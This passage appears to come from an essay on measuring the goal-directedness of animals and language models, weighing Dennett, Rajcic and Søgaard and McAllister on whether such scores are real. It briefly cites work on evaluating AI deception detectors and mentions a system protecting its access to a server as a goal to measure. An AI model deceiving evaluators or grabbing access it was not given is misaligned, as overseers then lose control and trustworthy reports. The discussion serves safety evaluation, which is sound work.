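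Animals are easier to interpret than language models because we already know roughly what animals want. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about an animal's goals in most situations, so an observer can assume the goal and infer the beliefs. If a hungry dog walks past unattended food, it probably hasn't noticed the food. For a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. A model that stops before its program passes the tests may not care about passing, or may believe that the program already passes.

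Some of the questions about the mouse may have no answer. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and has to say how many. The customer had no particular number in mind, and Dennett argues that language often forces people to state desires more precisely than they hold them. A mouse may likewise want cheese without wanting specifically this piece or just any piece. It would still have a goal, though a vague one.

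Dennett also expects fewer interpretations to fit as a system becomes more versatile. The circuit in a simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank. If the thermostat could also recognise shivering people and shop around for heating fuel, it would be hard to find another job that it fits.

### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the causal diagrams behind MEG model a single agent in an environment that is otherwise random. In their example, two mice are in a grid with cheese at one end. Neither mouse knows where it is, but each can smell the cheese and observe what the other decides. The mice move at the same time. Each decision depends on the other, so the diagram contains a loop and its probabilities can't be factored in the usual way.

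The loop is fairly easy to remove. If the mice move at the same instant, neither can react to the other's current move. If each reacts to the other's previous move, a diagram with separate variables for each time step has no loop. The strategic problem is harder. If the mice are competing and one heads away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do, which depends on what the second expects the first to do.

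Game theorists handle this by looking for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own policy. The observer has to make assumptions about whether the mice cooperate or compete and what each knows, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The observer could instead take one mouse's point of view and list possible models of the other, but that list also quickly becomes unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that allowing for mutual influence makes goal-directedness intractable to model.

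A smaller example shows that a mouse's score can depend heavily on how the observer models the other mouse. One piece of cheese is worth 3 and another is worth 1. If both mice go for the same piece, they fight and get nothing. The first mouse always goes for the large piece and the second always goes for the small one. Given what the first mouse does, the second is making the best choice (1 instead of 0), so it scores 1 on the scale from random to optimal. An observer who assumed that the first mouse moved at random would value the small piece at 0.5 and the large one at 1.5, and would give the second mouse a score of −1.

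The observer can avoid this error without solving the game by treating the first mouse's observed behavior as part of the environment. This stops working if the first mouse would react to a change in the second mouse's behavior. For example, if the first mouse would give up the large piece after one fight, the second mouse should have fought for it. The observer would then have to try other policies for the second mouse and see how the first responds. That is possible when the other agent is a program the observer can copy and restart, but much harder when it is a person. The argument is therefore a serious objection to scoring language models in long interactions with people, but not to every measurement with more than one agent.

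Rajcic and Søgaard propose instead to observe agents in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence, without attributing specific goals. As evidence that an animal can reach a goal without representing it, they cite a 2024 study by El-Gaby and colleagues in which neurons in mice tracked progress through a task. They accept that a simulation may stop being realistic as people find new uses for the models. Simulations also depend on a frame, because someone has to decide which situations to simulate and what counts as persistence.

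### Real patterns

Dennett's best answer to the charge that goals are only in the observer's mind is a general test for whether a pattern is real. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it bit by bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. The paper prints pictures made of 900 black and white dots. A program drew the same five black bars in each picture, then added random noise, more in some pictures than in others. Describing a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but if there is little noise, "five bars, with the following exceptions" is shorter.

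This is the same test as the message about the mouse's moves, and it explains how a score can depend on a model and still describe the system. The observer chooses the model, but how well it predicts depends on what the system does. Dennett compares this with betting, where someone can get rich by betting on a real pattern, while astrologers get rich only by selling their patterns to other people.

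Dennett's view still leaves room for disagreement. Suppose a mouse always goes left when the cheese is on the left, and picks a side at random when it is on the right. One observer predicts that the mouse will go to the cheese, and another that it will go left. Each is right 75% of the time, and each goal has a MEG of 0.13. Their predictions differ whenever the cheese is on the right, and each is right half of those times. A third observer, who says that the mouse likes cheese and the left side equally, does better than both, with a MEG of 0.35. Dennett argues that there need not always be a better theory like this. Two interpretations of a person could remain about equally good while making different predictions on important matters, and no further fact would show which one described the person's real beliefs and desires.

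*Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) argues that Dennett's test can't separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any set of data can be split into any pattern you like plus a remainder, so every pattern is present at some level of noise. Measurements of sea level, for example, show a bulge at the equator from the Earth's rotation, large hills and valleys from uneven gravity, and smaller variations from tides and currents. One oceanographer may study variations that another treats as noise. McAllister concludes that all patterns are real.

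McAllister argues that a bogus pattern could compress the data better than a real one if the other causes affecting the data happened to change in the right way. But if those causes now make the data follow the pattern, it is no longer bogus. McAllister's claim that any limit on how much noise a real pattern may contain is a convention is more convincing. The measures don't need such a limit, because they measure goal-directedness by degree. For example, a mouse that moves at random follows the pattern "goes to the cheese" with 50% noise, and its score is zero.

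### Speed, temperature and goals

A quantity can depend on a frame of reference and still be measurable. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h relative to a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both of the passenger's speeds are correct, and anyone who knows the frame can check them. *The Veto Variable* makes a similar point about MEG, which is interpreted relative to explicitly stated candidate goals.

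Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, offer a yes-or-no version of this idea. The observer specifies a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters, then checks whether the system's internal states change as consistent beliefs would and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs. The observer proposes the interpretation, but the system's dynamics determine whether it is consistent.

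The comparison with speed is limited because speeds can be converted from one frame to another by adding the speed of the train. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures. Dennett calls this analogy flawed because rival interpretations can lead to different predictions, while the two scales never do.

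MEG behaves like temperature when the observer rescales the utility function, since the score doesn't change. Changing the variables is different.

| Mouse | MEG for getting the cheese | MEG for the side where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that always goes left and the random mouse have the same score for cheese but different scores for the side, so no formula could convert one kind of score into the other. The first two mice also swap places in the ranking.

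Even the zero point depends on how the observer describes the system. MacDermott and colleagues note that the result may change if the observer describes actions or outcomes in finer detail. Suppose an observer counts "left slowly" and "left quickly" as separate actions, but has only one action for going right. Choosing uniformly at random then means going right a third of the time. A mouse that goes right half the time, and divides its left turns evenly between slow and quick, gets a MEG of 0.06 for wanting to be on the right, whereas it would score 0 if the observer counted only "left" and "right".

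MacDermott and colleagues interpret a score as the evidence that the chosen variables provide about goal-directedness. This implies that goal-directedness is something beyond the score, which Rajcic and Søgaard deny. Dennett could say that it is the pattern in the behaviour. Either way, the interpretation has a practical advantage, because scores for different variables don't contradict each other. Strong evidence that a system protects its access to a server still counts if it shows no sign of pursuing cheese.

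### Ranking, comparing and setting limits

All of these positions allow an observer to rank systems within one frame. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as practical tools if people state the assumptions behind them and use the measures only in suitable settings. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* ranks eight language models within one frame, since every model did the same tasks under the same rules. The ranking shows which models use their abilities more fully when stacking blocks, but it supports only a guess about other work.

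An observer can compare two frames when both are used to predict the same moves. For the mouse that always goes left, a preference for one side explains the moves better than a desire for cheese. Comparing two systems that each have their own frame makes much less sense. A mouse with a MEG of 0.19 for cheese and a program with a MEG of 0.19 for passing tests needn't be equally goal-directed, because the scores also depend on how many decisions and actions each observer counted. A ranking that held under several reasonable boundaries, baselines and sets of variables would be more convincing than any single score.

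A rule or safety policy could include a threshold if it also specified the frame. Speed limits work this way, since everyone understands them as relative to the road. McAllister's objection that thresholds are conventional doesn't matter here, because a rule can be a convention. The difficulty is choosing a frame that covers what people worry about. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) proposes its own criteria for agents and finds that a language model may meet them once it can use external tools, depending on how developers connect the tools. A rule based only on tests of the bare model could therefore miss the goal-directedness of the product people use.

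The rule would also have to list the outcomes to measure, and a low score for those is little evidence about any others. A high score could reasonably trigger closer scrutiny, but a system shouldn't be exempt from scrutiny because it scored low. Dennett notes that the choice between a simple, noisy pattern and a complicated, accurate one depends partly on how dangerous errors are. This is a reason for a safety test to include harmful goals among the candidates even when a harmless goal predicts most of the system's behavior.
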